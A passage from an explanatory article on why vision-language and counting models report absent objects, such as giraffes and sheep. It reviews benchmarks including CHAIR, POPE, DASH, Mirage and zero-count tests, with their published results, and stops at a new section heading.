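None of this explains why a model with 36% confidence in "two" gives that answer instead of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to scoring. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so answering "two" has an expected score of 0.36. Since a guess can't score lower than "I don't know", developers who select models by their test scores will tend to select ones that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

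"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. If "two" has a 36% chance of being correct and the penalty is 1, guessing it has an expected score of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so the model should abstain.

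The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

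The same paper also tests a way of reducing errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer looking at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers tried, including zero. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

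These were text questions about obscure facts, such as dates, that nobody can work out by thinking, so "I don't know" may be the best possible answer. But if the question is how many giraffes are in a clear photograph of a car park, the right answer is "none", and a model that answers "I don't know" has still failed to recognize that there are no giraffes. Abstaining suits questions that the photograph can't answer, like many of those in VizWiz, where it also earns credit.

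Scoring can thus explain why a model guesses, but which answer it guesses depends on what it has learned from the data. Penalties for wrong answers would not stop every such guess either. The model in the counting example gives a 91% probability that there is at least one giraffe. That probability is well calibrated for its training data and exceeds even the 90% threshold, so the model should answer "yes" when asked whether there are any. But that answer would be wrong for 95% of its users' pictures with the same sign of emptiness.

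## Do models report objects that their training data lead them to expect?

If the arithmetic describes real models, they should falsely report objects that are common in the training data more often than uncommon ones. They should also be more likely to falsely report objects that usually accompany something in the picture. To check this, researchers mostly use one of two methods of counting false reports.

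### Invented objects in captions

The older measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A program goes through a model's caption and uses a list of synonyms to match its words to COCO's 80 categories, so that "player", for example, counts as a person. It then checks each object against COCO's labels and the captions people wrote for the same picture. It needs both, because people leave objects out of captions and also call many things a table that COCO doesn't label "dining table". There are two scores:

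$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

One captioning model described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", but the image contained no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so the caption's CHAIR$_i$ is 0.33 and its CHAIR$_s$ is 1.

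Image captioning models from 2018 mentioned an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. Furniture accounted for 20–50% of these absent objects, and nearly every model added dining tables most often. The word "sitting" often appeared shortly before the mention of the table. Models also tended to add a laptop when the picture showed a cat, and a chair when it showed a dog.

To find out why captioners mention absent objects, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one program to predict the next word of a caption without the picture, and another to predict objects from the picture alone. When a captioner added a fork to a plate of broccoli, the first program's top prediction was also "fork", while the second predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The researchers then compared five versions of one captioner, most of them with parts removed. The versions that mentioned more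 absent objects made errors more like those of the word-only program. This is a correlation across five related models, but it fits the idea that a captioner with poor visual information completes the sentence with the words that usually follow.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on caption length. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, an early vision-language model, for "a short caption" and found invented objects in 32.7% of its answers. When they asked for "a brief description", the average caption grew from 64 words to 91, and the share with invented objects rose to 62.7%. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words with either prompt, and less than 4% of its captions contained invented objects. A longer caption has more chances to include a mistake, so a model can get a good score by writing short captions.

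CHAIR also misses anything outside the 80 categories. It would catch the pink umbrella that InstructBLIP added to Shane's giraffe photograph, but not the parsley that Bard added to her pie. It also has no step for negation, so it would presumably count sheep as a hallucinated object in a caption that correctly said "there are no sheep."

Research with CHAIR still uses old models. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) test the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* on LLaVA-1.5, Shikra and MiniGPT-4, all from 2023. Without the method, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR$_s$ of 53.0%, but we can't infer from this how a leading model performs in 2026.

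### Absent objects chosen in three ways

Li and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on caption length. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs. Each photograph gets three questions about objects it contains and three about objects it doesn't. The researchers choose the absent objects in one of three ways:

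- In the *random* setting, they pick any absent categories.
- In the *popular* setting, they pick the absent categories that are most frequent in the dataset.
- In the *adversarial* setting, they pick the absent categories that most often appear with the objects in the picture.

All three settings use the same photographs and the same questions about present objects, so a difference in results between settings must come from the choice of absent objects. A model that always answers "yes" is right half the time.

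Each cell in the table gives the random, popular and adversarial results, in that order, as percentages. The results for the first three models come from Li and colleagues, those for the next two from Neuhaus and Hein's *RePOPE* (2025), and those for the last two from *To See or To Please* (2026). The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Absent objects reported as present |
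|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 54.4 / 52.4 / 50.8 | 95.4 / 97.4 / 99.1 | 91 / 95 / 98 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 / 68.3 / 66.6 | 54.8 / 64.1 / 66.7 | 27 / 46 / 50 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 / 81.4 / 74.4 | 55.2 / 62.6 / 69.0 | 16 / 31 / 45 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 94.7 / 89.1 / 84.7 | 48.7 / 54.4 / 58.8 | 4 / 15 / 24 |
| Ovis2-8B | 92.3 / 90.5 / 88.6 | 43.7 / 45.5 / 47.4 | 1 / 5 / 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 91.5 / 88.0 / 81.5 | 41.5 / 45.0 / 51.5 | 0 / 7 / 20 |
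| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0 / 88.5 / 85.0 | 43.0 / 46.5 / 50.0 | 1 / 8 / 15 |

LLaVA's result shows a general habit of answering "yes" and is almost no evidence about particular objects. The newer models don't have that habit. Qwen3-VL-32B reported none of the randomly chosen absent objects, but it reported a fifth of the absent objects that usually accompany what was in the picture. The two Qwen3-VL results come from only 200 questions per setting, about half of them on absent objects, so the gap between 15% and 20% could easily be chance. The rise from almost zero for randomly chosen objects is much too large to be chance.

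Neuhaus and Hein's larger test shows the same pattern. All 17 models they tested made more false reports in the popular setting than in the random one, and still more in the adversarial one. On average, the models reported 2.8% of the random absent objects, 9.1% of the popular ones and 14.7% of the adversarial ones.

### How much of this is bad labels?

Some of these false reports are correct answers that COCO's labels mark as wrong. Two people rechecked all 500 photographs for RePOPE. In the random setting, only 0.3% of the supposedly absent objects were present. The share was 2.6% in the popular setting and 2.2% in the adversarial one, where another 7.3% were ambiguous. An object that usually appears in such scenes is more likely to be there unnoticed, perhaps as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw.

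The labels for present objects were worse, with 9.3% wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. For example, annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Correcting these labels nearly doubled the number of false reports in the random setting for most models, because the models had made the same mistakes as the annotators.

The pattern remains after the correction. The table shows the share of absent objects that were reported as present by each of the four models that did best on the corrected random questions. The shares are calculated from Neuhaus and Hein's counts.

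| Model | Random | Popular and adversarial together |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| Ovis2-8B | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 6.9% | 17.6% |

At the accuracy of current models, label errors can outnumber the models' real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that sometimes answers after a single look at the picture. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of these quick answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and 41 were about ambiguous cases, leaving 56 real mistakes. Small differences between good models on the original POPE therefore mean very little.

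POPE also has a gap that better labels can't fix. Li and colleagues used only photographs with several labelled objects, so the test includes no empty hillsides or bare rooms. Shane's taggers reported sheep in scenes like these, and a model could do well on POPE but still fail on them.

### Frequency or plausibility?

Li and colleagues also checked whether the objects that models wrongly mention in captions are common ones. Across four models, 42–55% of the wrongly mentioned objects for a typical picture belonged to COCO's ten most frequent categories, whereas an even spread over 80 categories would give 12.5%. For pictures with a dining table, 56–66% of the wrongly mentioned objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

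These figures support the prediction less than they seem to. A model mentions common objects more often, so it would invent more of them even if every mention had the same chance of being wrong. POPE avoids this problem by testing each object with a direct question. But how often objects appear together in COCO partly reflects how often they appear together in the world. Chairs often stand around tables, so a model could report chairs because of COCO, because of other training data, or because the picture shows a chair-like shape where a chair would normally be. Researchers would have to change the training data to tell whether they are responsible.

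### Changing which objects appear together

Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioners on a split of COCO in which no pair of objects in the test captions had occurred together in the training captions. The share of captions that named an absent object rose from 15.4% to 21.3% for the weakest captioner, from 10.8% to 14.1% for a second and from 8.4% to 11.3% for a third. It fell from 7.4% to 6.2% for a fourth, Neural Baby Talk, but that captioner's object detector had trained on pictures from the new test set. The comparison is imperfect because the test pictures changed along with the pairings. Still, the rise is what one would expect if captioners add objects that often appeared in training alongside the ones in the picture.

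Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, changed which objects appeared together in the training data. They gave two captioners, UpDown and AoA, a list of the objects in each picture as an extra input. During further training, they replaced an object in both the caption and the list in about half of the examples. "A person is playing with a dog" might become "a fork is playing with a dog", although the picture still showed a person. They chose the replacements at random or in ways that favoured rare pairs. One method kept a running count of the pairs and chose replacements to make all pairs equally common.

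The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object. In normal use, the list comes from an object detector, which makes mistakes. For the last two columns, the researchers supplied COCO's labels instead.

| Version | UpDown | AoA | UpDown, COCO's labels | AoA, COCO's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 | 9.1 | | |
| With object list | 6.4 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| List, random replacements | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
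| List, pairs evened out | 5.9 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

For UpDown, the list accounted for most of the drop. Evening out the pairs then lowered the rate by half a percentage point, or about 25 of the 5,000 test captions, which could be chance. AoA's fall from 4.4% to 2.7% is less likely to be chance. Biten and colleagues conclude that evening out the pairs reduces invented objects.

Another of their experiments suggests a different reading. A caption about a fork playing with a dog matches the list but not the picture, so this training teaches a captioner to rely on the list. When the researchers blanked out the list and left only the visual information, UpDown invented objects in 9.2% of captions after training on the usual pairings and in 9.8% after training on the evened-out ones. When they blanked out the visual information instead, the evened-out training lowered the rate from 35.8% to 20.2%.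 The captioner had become better at using the list, but there is no sign that it had stopped inferring surfboards from beaches.

The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that co-occurrence in training data causes false reports. Stronger evidence would come from adding real photographs of unusual pairs of objects, or of beaches without surfboards, to the training data and changing nothing else.

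### Settings without the object

Another approach is to change the test pictures rather than the training data. Shane did this when she erased the sheep from her Scottish photograph. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) does something similar on a very large scale by searching the web for pictures that suggest an object without containing it.

For each of 380 kinds of object, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a vision-language model wrongly report the object. A program finds real photographs that fit each description and discards any in which an object detector finds even a faint sign of the object. It asks the vision-language model a question such as "Can you see a ptarmigan in this image?" If the answer is "yes", the program finds similar photographs and checks whether they produce the same mistake. In a second version, an image generator makes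 pictures designed to produce a false "yes", which the program uses to search for real photographs.

Augustin and colleagues ran the search on three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They found more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures, about 950,000 pictures in all. PaliGemma reported ptarmigans, a kind of grouse, on mountainsides where there were none, and cellos in pictures of sheet music. Some of these pictures also led newer models, including Qwen2-VL-72B, to report absent objects.

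These are setting errors like Azure's sheep, and they show that the problem isn't confined to a few funny examples. They don't show how common such errors are, because the program searches for pictures that cause them. Some of the pictures have no obvious link to the object. PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, possibly because some beads have a leopard pattern. One LLaVA-NeXT model reported dams in cartoons of frogs, which co-occurrence in photographs doesn't explain well.

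Other tests keep the object and change its surroundings, as in ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unexpected rooms. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Classifiers often misclassified objects on misleading backgrounds, although more accurate classifiers depended less on the background. Augustin and colleagues mention a classifier that fails to recognize a cow on a beach because there is no grass.

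*SpurLens* (2025) automatically searches for such cues in vision-language models and lists candidates for each object, such as canals for gondolas and diplomas for graduation caps. A model that relies on canals to recognize gondolas may report a gondola on an empty canal and miss one in a car park.

### Answers with no picture at all

The most direct way to find a model's prior is to ask it about an image without providing one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories from medicine to geography, and sent them to models without any image. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without expressing doubt.

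The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. When the researchers added typical benchmark instructions, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The models invented car number plates, expiry dates and medical findings. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of 19,004 examples, including some with unrelated or blank images, and found rates between 57.3% and 75.0% across 14 models.

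These models are recent, so old and small systems aren't the only ones that describe things that aren't there. But the wording of the questions contributes. One question, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", presupposes both an X-ray and a fracture. Accepting that premise is an error, and the error rate might be lower for neutral questions. Failing to notice that an image is missing is also a different mistake from reporting sheep in a picture of an empty field.

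The models' inventions reveal more about their priors. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but it was outnumbered by diseases taken together, including melanoma and heart attacks that need immediate treatment. Selection bias would explain this well, since doctors are more likely to publish or discuss an image that shows something wrong. The request for a diagnosis would also explain it well, since people usually ask for one when they suspect an illness, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

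Models can also answer many benchmark questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks this way and found that they kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. This figure slightly overstates the problem because random guessing gets some answers right. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, a random guess is right 20% of the time. The researchers found that GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 62% with them, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% and 69%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore got more than half of its accuracy on MicroVQA from the images.

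These models use pictures far better than the network that Agrawal and colleagues tested in 2015, which gained only seven points from having them. But a question can still reveal much of its answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the images. Tested on a held-out part of the same benchmark, again without images, it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average.

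A model that scores high without the image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without the image, because a single answer doesn't show whether the image affected it. *To See or To Please* reports that Qwen2.5-VL's answers stayed largely the same when the researchers hid the image. Yet the model's share of "yes" answers on POPE rose by only about one point from the random setting to the adversarial one, so POPE alone would not have revealed the problem.

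*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses a harder case, in which the model gets a real image of the right kind but not the one the question is about. After training to decline such questions, the models stopped inventing answers for blank images. They still invented answers for some of the wrong images, and also refused some questions they could have answered. A wrong chest X-ray is harder to detect than a blank image because it still looks like the sort of picture that goes with the question. An empty green hillside similarly looks like the sort of picture that has sheep in it.

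### Are rare objects invented or missed?

Giraffes appear in only about half as many COCO pictures as the average category, so a model that simply favoured common objects would report many other objects before giraffes. This counts against Shane's explanation that models report giraffes that aren't there because giraffes are common in the data.

When something is rare in the training data, models usually err by missing it. In 2024, Udandarao and colleagues compared how often concepts appeared in web training data with how well CLIP and similar models recognized them. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered accuracy by about the same amount. In a test where the model has to pick a name for the object, a low score on a rare concept means that it often chose another name.

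A model that fails to recognize an object can also report one that isn't there. Rohrbach and colleagues trained captioners on a version of COCO with certain objects held out, then tested them on pictures that included those objects. For one captioner, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 12.1%. A captioner that has never learned the word for an object may name a more familiar one instead, much as taggers labeled goats in trees as birds.

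POPE can't show how often models miss rare objects, because COCO's researchers favoured common objects when they chose the categories. On POPE's corrected labels, which error is more common depends on the model. Averaged across the three settings, PaliGemma-3B missed about 157 present objects and reported 53 absent ones, while InternVL2.5-26B missed 12 present objects and reported 215 absent ones.

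DASH shows that a model can also report an uncommon object that is absent, if the image shows a setting typical of photographs of that object. Few photographs contain a ptarmigan, but a large share of the ptarmigan photographs that people post probably show a mountainside. A model can therefore miss most of the ptarmigans in its users' pictures and still report one on a slope where there is none. For the same reason, a model might well report a giraffe in a picture of an empty savannah.

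## What do models answer when the correct count is zero?

A model could report a giraffe on an empty savannah and still answer "none" when asked how many giraffes are in the picture. It could also make the mistake only when asked to count. Testing Shane's claim about counting therefore means asking for a number when the right answer is zero. The largest such tests use programs built only for counting, and smaller ones use general vision-language models.

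### Elephants in a picture of marbles

A text-guided counter takes a photograph and the name of an object, and outputs a count. Developers usually train and test these counters on FSC-147, a collection of 6,135 photographs that nearly all show many objects of a single kind, such as eggs or sea shells. *LVLM-Count* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Ghofrani and Fountoulakis, 2024) reports that every photograph in FSC-147 contains at least seven of the object to be counted, so the correct count is never zero.

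In *Mind the Prompt*, Ciampi, Messina and colleagues (2024) point out that the standard test prompts counting models only for the object that is in the photograph. Their benchmark, PrACo (Prompt-Aware Counting), adds a *negative-label test*. They removed the few photographs that show several kinds of object, then prompted models to count objects that each remaining photograph lacks, such as skis in a picture of eggs, so the correct count is always zero.

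They measure the error with the normalized mean of negative predictions, or NMN. Let $T_i$ be the number of objects in photograph $i$, $A_i$ the set of absent objects asked about, and $c_i(a)$ the program's count for absent object $a$. Over $N$ photographs,

$$\text{NMN}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\left(\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{a\in A_i}c_i(a)\right).$$

Suppose a photograph shows 20 marbles, and a program reports 18 elephants, 4 skis and 2 eggs. The average false count is 8, and dividing it by the 20 marbles gives 0.4 for this photograph. The measure includes this division because reporting ten dogs in a crowd of 1,000 people is a smaller mistake than reporting ten in a nearly empty scene.

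A perfect counter has an NMN of 0. A program that counts accurately but ignores the name would answer 20 every time, for elephants as well as marbles, and would have an NMN of 1.

In *Does it Really Count?*, Pacini, Ciampi and colleagues (2026) extended the test from five counters to ten, all from 2023 and 2024. They also collected MUCCA, a set of 200 web photographs, each showing two to seven of 45 kinds of object. For each photograph, they asked about every kind that was absent, which gave 38 to 43 questions whose correct answer was zero. They asked only about these 45 kinds because other kinds of object might be in the background without a label.

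The table gives their results, plus a row from Ciampi and colleagues for the unmodified version of DAVE. The last column is the average miscount when the program is asked about the object that is in the image.

| Counter | NMN, FSC-147 | NMN, MUCCA | Average miscount, FSC-147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Count | 1.27 | 0.95 | 17.6 |
| UPC | 1.21 | 1.07 | 15.8 |
| VLCounter | 1.15 | 0.66 | 17.0 |
| PseCo | 1.05 | 1.07 | 17.1 |
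| ZSC | 1.04 | 0.95 | 21.4 |
| CounTX | 0.95 | 1.25 | 15.9 |
| TFPOC | 0.75 | 0.44 | 24.8 |
| GroundingREC | 0.35 | 0.18 | 22.7 |
| CountGD | 0.11 | 0.09 | 16.0 |
| DAVE, modified | 0.08 | 0.21 | 15.2 |
| DAVE, unmodified | 1.05 | | 15.2 |

Six of the ten counters have an NMN of about 1 or more on FSC-147, so on average they report at least roughly as many absent objects as there are real objects in the picture. In 62% of the photographs, CLIP-Count's average answer for absent objects was at least as close to the true count of the object present as its answer for that object. The standard test does not reveal these errors. UPC, for example, has one of the lowest average miscounts in the table but the second-highest NMN.

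The two versions of DAVE have the same average miscount but very different NMNs. DAVE sorts the objects in a picture into groups and keeps the group that best fits the name. If the picture has only one group, the unmodified program skips the comparison and counts that group, so it gives the same number whatever the name is. Ciampi and colleagues changed this by also giving the program the name of the object that is there. The modified program rejects a group unless the requested name fits it at least 85% as well as the true name does. They argue that an image classifier could supply the true name in practice, but the modified program's NMN of 0.08 is not comparable with the other scores because the program needs that name to reject an absent object.

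CountGD's 0.11 is better evidence that a counter can handle absent objects, because it had no such help. In the FSC-147 examples that Pacini and colleagues show, CountGD consistently gives zero or close to it for absent objects, but it makes some clear errors on MUCCA.

However, an NMN doesn't measure how often a program answers zero. A score of 0.1 could come from a program that always reports a tenth as many absent objects as real ones, or from one that answers zero nine times in ten and counts everything in the picture the tenth time. Many counters also assign a fraction of an object to each small area of the picture and add up the fractions, so their total may rarely be exactly zero, even when it rounds to zero. Skill aside, scores on MUCCA tend to be lower because $T_i$ there includes every kind of object in the picture, so a program that mistakes only one of those kinds for the absent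 object will score below 1.

Pacini and colleagues also checked whether counters make larger errors when the absent object's name is similar to that of an object in the picture. The effect was clearest for CLIP-Count, CounTX and VLCounter. Similarity made less difference for DAVE, CountGD and UPC, which they interpreted as robustness. That is reasonable for CountGD, which rarely gives large false counts. But UPC has an NMN of 1.07 on the same photographs, so its result more likely means that the name has little effect on its count.

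### How a counter can learn to disregard the name

These false counts seem to occur because the model counts something else in the picture under the wrong name, rather than because of a prior that favours "two". Training on photographs that each show one kind of object could easily produce this error.

Suppose each training photograph $I$ comes with only one name, $g(I)$, and that name is always right. Take any counter $M(I,P)$ that uses both the photograph and a name $P$. One could replace it with a program that uses only the photograph,

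$$M'(I)=M(I,g(I)),$$

and the training loss would be exactly the same. Nothing in the data favours the program that uses the name. The simpler one only has to find whatever is repeated in the picture and count it, which gives the right answer for marbles and the same answer for elephants. The two programs differ only on pictures with several kinds of object, or on requests for something absent, and FSC-147 has few of the former and none of the latter.

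Pacini and colleagues trace the problem to earlier counters. In many of them, users drew boxes around a few examples of the object in the picture, so the object had to be there. Researchers then replaced the boxes with text but still assumed the object was present.

The training data can't be the whole explanation, though. TFPOC had no training in counting, and its NMN is still 0.75. It first finds parts of the picture that match the name and then counts whatever resembles them, so it may miscount when the best match is poor. Unmodified DAVE fails because its developers wrote a rule that assumes the named object is in the picture.

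CountGD has a fairly low NMN even though its developers trained it on FSC-147. They started from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box only where the match with a text description passes a threshold, so it draws no boxes if nothing passes. GroundingREC starts from the same detector and also has a fairly low NMN. CountGD probably kept some of Grounding DINO's ability to return no boxes, although the counting data did not reward this. Training on these data therefore allows a counter to ignore the object's name but does not force it to.

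### When the name matters too much

Models trained on VQA questions can fail in the opposite way, by relying on the object named in the question and hardly using the picture. The Odd-Even test, which changed how often even and odd counts were correct, gave some evidence of this. *Learning Reasoning Mechanisms for Unbiased Question-based Counting*, by Dancette, Cadene and colleagues, adds a test closer to the giraffe example, because it changes the usual answer separately for each object.

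They identified the object to be counted in each TallyQA question, then split the questions so that each object's answers had different frequencies in the training and test sets. For example, the answer to most questions about tables might be "one" in the training set and "three" in the test set. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary TallyQA | Usual answers changed for each object |
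|---|---|---|
| Question only | 42.4 | 0.6 |
| Image only | 38.1 | 21.6 |
| Counter | 62.6 | 0.6 |
| RCN | 65.5 | 2.0 |
| RCN, trained with RUBi | 59.8 | 31.0 |
| Spatial Counting Network | 57.4 | 34.8 |

The usual answers had changed so thoroughly that the question-only model was right only 0.6% of the time. RCN, which also had the image, was right only 2% of the time. Guessing at random with the training frequencies would have given 19.5%, and the image-only model got 21.6%. Seeing the question lowered accuracy because the name of the object led the model to an answer that was now nearly always wrong.

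RUBi, a training method designed to stop a model from relying on the question alone, raised RCN's accuracy to 31.0%, so RCN could have made better use of the image. The Spatial Counting Network did slightly better. It adds up scores for the regions of an image, so it can in principle reach zero by giving every region a low score.

Dancette and colleagues don't give a separate figure for questions with the answer zero, so this is indirect evidence for Shane's claim. But it shows that a model can learn a usual number for each object and repeat it almost regardless of the picture. If nearly all the training questions about giraffes had the answer "two", a model like RCN would probably answer "two" when asked how many giraffes are in a picture of an empty car park.

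### What general vision-language models answer

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues tested zero counts in larger vision-language models while developing a method to improve the counting of large groups. The method divides a picture into parts without cutting through any of the objects, has a model count the objects in each part, and adds up the answers. A nonzero count for a part without the object would make the total too high, so they checked what the models answered for such parts.

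The check used 102 questions about photographs from PASCAL VOC. About ten of the photographs produced at least one part without the object, and half of those didn't contain the object at all. The researchers first asked a plain counting question, then added "Say 0 if you do not see any."

| Model | Positive answers, plain question | Positive answers, added sentence | Average answer, plain question | Average answer, added sentence |
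|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 18% | 2.24 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 42% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Even with the plain question, all three models answered zero more often than not. Judging from the table, positive answers averaged about 2 for GPT-4o and about 5 for Gemma 3, so Gemma 3 wasn't just mistaking one ambiguous shape for the object.

The sample is tiny. The six percentages are consistent with 33 answers per model for each prompt, perhaps from testing 11 parts three times each. If so, GPT-4o's improvement from 39% to 15% means it gave 5 wrong answers instead of 13. All three models improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they were tested on the same few pictures.

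The parts were probably also harder than a typical picture without the object. They came from areas that a detector had marked as possibly containing it, and the researchers had set the detector's threshold low to avoid missing anything. Many of the parts may therefore have contained something that looked a bit like the object. Models might well report an absent object less often than these percentages suggest when shown a clear photograph with nothing similar in it.

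The added sentence probably works because a "how many" question suggests there is something to count, and the sentence removes that suggestion, raising the prior for zero. It led the models to switch to zero on many parts without the object, but the comparison includes only such parts, so it can't show how often the sentence made a model answer zero when the object was there. The full method, which included the sentence, still counted PASCAL VOC objects more accurately on average than the models did alone, so false zeros can't have been very common.

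The same researchers tested models on TallyQA questions with true counts from 0 to 15, and on photographs of penguin colonies from a test set with counts from 0 to 213. They report results for all counts together, with no separate figure for zero. A model could get every zero wrong without raising its average error much, because answering "one" instead of "none" adds little when other answers are off by dozens.

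### The colour of an absent aeroplane

A false-premise question is a stricter test than a count, because no colour or number can be a correct answer. Well before the current models, Ray and colleagues (2016) and Mahendru and colleagues (2017) treated deciding whether a question fits the picture as a task of its own. Mahendru and colleagues counted a question as irrelevant if the picture lacked any object or relationship that the question assumes.

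Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness Assessment of Recent Large Vision-Language Models*, asked four models "What color is the airplane in the picture?" about three COCO photographs without an aeroplane. MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra named a colour every time, while GPT-4V always replied that there was no aeroplane.

Three photographs are too few to show that a model always names a colour. A model that did so only half the time would still name one for all three photographs one time in eight. Jiang and colleagues say they chose these three examples because the results resembled those of their other tests, but they give no totals for the other tests.

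Each model also had to count something in three photographs. GPT-4V got all three counts wrong, while the other models each got one right. So in this small sample, the model that correctly rejected every absent aeroplane was the worst at counting objects that were present. Recognizing that an object is absent doesn't require the ability to tell six from seven, so a model's general counting score may be a poor guide to how it handles zero.

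In one example, LLaVA-1.5 accurately described a photograph of sand dunes, but when asked whether the picture contained a camouflaged object and what it was, it reported a person standing on the sand. Shikra correctly answered "no" to the question about a camouflaged object, but added a distant tree when asked to describe the dunes. A false premise can therefore lead a model to invent an object, but models can also invent objects without one.

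Jiang and colleagues ran larger tests with yes-or-no questions and concluded that the three open models answer "yes" too often. This is true for most of the datasets. When asked about polyps in images from inside the colon, the models answered "yes" for 95–99% of the images, though only 25% contained a polyp. But Shikra answered "yes" for only 5% of the images in another dataset, where about half contained a camouflaged object. The tendency to say "yes" depends on what the question is about, just as it varied by question type in the first VQA dataset.

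### Does any model always give a positive number?

The clearest case is the unmodified version of DAVE. When a photograph shows only one kind of object, DAVE gives the same count whatever the user asks for. If a user asks for elephants in a picture of marbles, it reports the number of marbles it detects. A rule in the program causes this, so it isn't an example of what Shane described, a model that gives positive numbers because of the questions people asked.

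The evidence for Visual Chatbot, the system she was talking about, is still only her recollection that it "almost always" reported at least one giraffe. The behaviour of Counter and RCN makes that believable for a model of its time, but doesn't show whether Visual Chatbot was repeating a usual number for giraffes or counting something else in the picture, as CLIP-Count does. Its answers for pictures with different numbers of other objects could have distinguished the two. If it was counting cars as giraffes, for example, its answers would have risen with the number of cars.

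GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Qwen2-VL answered zero in more than half of the cases, even when they weren't told that zero was a possible answer. The newest model in these tests is Gemma 3, from 2025, so the tests don't cover the leading models of 2026. The POPE results for Qwen3-VL are indirect evidence about newer models. Its false reports were mostly of objects that usually accompany something in the picture. If counting follows the same pattern, such a model would nearly always answer "none" when asked to count giraffes in a picture of a car park, but would make more mistakes with a picture of an empty savannah.

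Counting may not follow the same pattern, because "How many giraffes are there?" suggests more strongly that a giraffe is present than "Is there a giraffe?", the form of question used in POPE. Researchers could measure the effect of the wording by asking a model both questions about the same photographs and counting how often it answers "no" to the yes-or-no question but gives a positive number for the other.

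## Can an expected number override what the image shows?

Researchers can also alter an object that is present, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg, to test whether the model reports the number of legs in the picture or the number that dogs usually have. The dog is in the picture and the model can recognize it, so a wrong count can't come from a missing object.

In July 2023, a giraffe without spots was born at a zoo in Tennessee, probably the first anywhere since 1972. Shane showed it to MMICL and InstructBLIP in the trial she called unscientific. According to AI Weirdness, MMICL gave its color as "brown and white or tan with brown spots", among other answers. InstructBLIP answered "striped" when she asked whether it was striped, spotted or plain, and "spotted" when she listed "spotted" first. An ordinary baby giraffe got the same range of answers, including "striped", so the trial is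 weak evidence that the models relied on what giraffes usually look like. The order of the words seems to have mattered more than the animal. A convincing test needs many altered pictures, and the same questions about unaltered ones.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

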